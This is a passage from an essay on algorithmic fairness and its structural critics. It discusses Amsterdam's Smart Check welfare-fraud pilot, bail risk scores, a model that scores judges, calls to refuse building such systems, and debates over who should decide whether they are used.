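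Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing a court date, one because he has no transport and the other because he plans to flee. Both would get the same risk score. A court that looked for the cause could offer the first defendant a lift and release him. Amsterdam could likewise have tested whether clearer forms or a phone call reduced errors in applications.

In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) borrow from anthropology the idea that researchers should study powerful people as well as those with little power. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a model that does this by scoring judges. Tools for defendants often predict "failure to appear" in court, so this model predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, which its makers define as a bail decision that keeps someone in jail for more than 48 hours. They added facts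 about the judges, such as marital status and education, that courts record for defendants but not for judges.

The judge model scored 79% on a standard test of how well it ranked cases, where 50% is no better than chance. The Public Safety Assessment, which is used on defendants, scored 66.4%. The two tools predict different things, so the higher score does not make the judge model better. Its label is also crude, since it counts every detention over 48 hours as a constitutional failure although courts have not ruled on each one. But a judge who objected to being scored on his marital status would be making a complaint that many defendants could also make.

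The project also shows why such research is rare. Its makers had obtained court records for an earlier study of bail decisions, but the state paused that study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky.

While developing Smart Check, Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

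### Refusing to build

Some critics think that certain systems should not exist, however well they work. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin is among the best known, and the subtitle of her 2019 book *Race After Technology* includes the phrase "abolitionist tools". The term "abolitionist" comes from movements to end slavery and, later, prisons, whose members wanted to abolish an institution rather than improve it. Benjamin argues that designers can unintentionally deepen racial inequality by not thinking carefully about systemic racism.

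After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems were less accurate for women and people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. Nabil Hassein argued that equal accuracy was the wrong aim for police surveillance, because recognising Black people more reliably would make it easier to police them oppressively. Abebe and colleagues credit Hassein with first making this point publicly. Several US cities have since banned the police from using facial recognition.

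De Zwart made a similar argument about Smart Check. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find. But his main objection, which a successful pilot would not have answered, was that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its residents will do.

The city stopped Smart Check because it performed badly. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Some staff wanted another year to improve it. The case supports those who doubted that debiasing would work in practice, but it leaves open whether the city should have used the model if it had worked.

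### What refusal leaves in place

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said the city had decided to return to a process that is also biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2019 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Investigators can rerun a model with one fact changed, as Joe Collier did at St George's, but they cannot do this with a caseworker's mind. Green quotes the same work as saying that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles". Smart Check gives this argument some support. The city gave reporters the code and ran their tests on its data, and the project led the city to measure its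 caseworkers' bias. But detection has not yet led to a correction, and access like this is rare. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material in other investigations.

There is also some evidence that models could make better decisions than people. In a 2018 simulation of bail decisions, Kleinberg and another group of colleagues estimated that following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities would shrink in both cases.

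Judges use discretion when applying algorithmic risk scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties released more people than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, so white defendants benefited more. Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

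Green replies that there are options besides a biased algorithm and a biased official. Amsterdam, for instance, could have investigated fewer people or trained its caseworkers to avoid the errors it had found. This is a good answer to the claim that a city must automate or do nothing. But critics who ask a city to refuse a model still have to say who will review applications and by what rules.

### Four uses for computing

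Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism of fairness research but argue that computing can still support deeper reform. They describe four ways it can do so, each with its own risk.

| Role | What computing can do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Measure a problem | People may aim for a better measurement without solving the problem |
| Formaliser | Force an institution to state its goals precisely | Goals that are hard to quantify may drop out |
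| Rebuttal | Show what technology cannot do | People may respond by improving the technology |
| Synecdoche | Use a technical case to draw attention to a larger problem | The larger problem may get lost |

The formalising role is the least obvious. Suppose a city has one subsidy to give, which would reduce either family A's chance of a financial crisis from 50% to 20% or family B's from 80% to 70%. A city that wants the fewest crises overall should help A, but one that wants to protect the family at greatest risk should help B. Officials could talk about "helping families in need" for years without noticing that they disagreed about which goal mattered more, but they would have to choose one to program the decision.

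Smart Check served all four purposes to some extent. The tests revealed bias in the model and among caseworkers. To choose the false positive share, the city had to say how it wanted to distribute mistaken investigations. The pilot showed that the model did not do what the city had promised, and the reporting brought attention to welfare recipients' older complaints. None of this required the city to keep using the model, which suggests that institutions can sometimes learn from building a system they should not deploy. The city could have learned some of this without an algorithm, for example by testing caseworkers for bias.

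### From criticism to research

Structural critics have often said more about whether to build a system than about how to design it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, calls such questions "blunt" but vitally important. Narayanan helped write the fairness textbook described earlier and found the work disillusioning. He now thinks an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people.

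Turning a broad criticism into a research task is difficult. In *Decolonising Bias in Organisational Systems*, Ibitoye and Kolade (2026) argue that fairness is more than statistical parity and that algorithmic bias has colonial roots. They then train four standard models on Adult, a dataset of 1994 income data, using an existing debiasing method for one of them. They acknowledge the data's age and the politics of its categories, but their experiment resembles those that critics fault. *Colonial structures in AI* (2026), a review of Latin American research, focuses more on how structures reproduce themselves than on how communities respond.

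Other work shows that the difficulty can be overcome. The model that scores judges is one example. Another is *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020), which develops formal alternatives to fairness based on how an algorithm affects inequality and who has power over decisions.

Narayanan proposes a middle course of studying the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", which includes an agency's goals, the rules or models that turn those goals into policy, and the staff who apply the policy to individual people. Traditional agencies often work out their goals while choosing between policies and never state them separately. A model needs a stated goal from the start, and its developers may choose whatever is easiest to predict, as at CarCorp.

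This approach raises questions that researchers can answer with data. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify jailing them. Other researchers have compared the value of improving a model with that of spending the same money on helping more people.

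Amsterdam could have made that comparison. Council member Elisabeth IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. The city could have compared the two uses of about €535,000 by counting errors prevented, people wrongly investigated and residents who received benefits they were owed. It could also have tested whether caseworkers relied too much on the model's flags.

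Narayanan's proposal is the most useful of these for a researcher deciding what to do next, but it requires an agency to open its files and let outsiders observe its staff. It also gives no way to weigh an hour of a wrongly investigated person's time against a euro of recovered benefits.

### Who should decide?

Green thinks the people a system affects should have a significant say in whether to use it at all. Narayanan thinks decisions about how far to correct past injustice belong to democratic politics, and that a fairness measure the public rejects will meet fierce resistance. These views can conflict: voters might, for example, support strict fraud checks that most welfare recipients oppose. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States.

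Amsterdam consulted many people but gave few of them any power. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council could change the list of variables but could not stop the pilot. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and IJmker felt officials were informing them rather than asking them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the Participation Council would ever have approved it, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

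Better procedures might not have changed the Participation Council's mind. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which being able to appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it. A right to appeal helps someone after a wrongful investigation, but the council objected to the investigations themselves.

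Who gets to decide also depends on how people describe a failure. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, recounts research by Mike Ananny, who helped the University of Southern California investigate software for supervising remote exams. The software made more errors with dark-skinned students. The university could treat this as a fault in the code, which the vendor should fix. It could also blame the assumption that every student had a quiet room, or its own reliance on large classes with few staff, neither of which the vendor could change.

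In the same way, if Smart Check's problem was a bad threshold, the data scientists could have fixed it. If the problem was that the city investigated too many people, the city council could have changed local policy. But a city spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish", and nobody in Amsterdam's city hall could change the national system.
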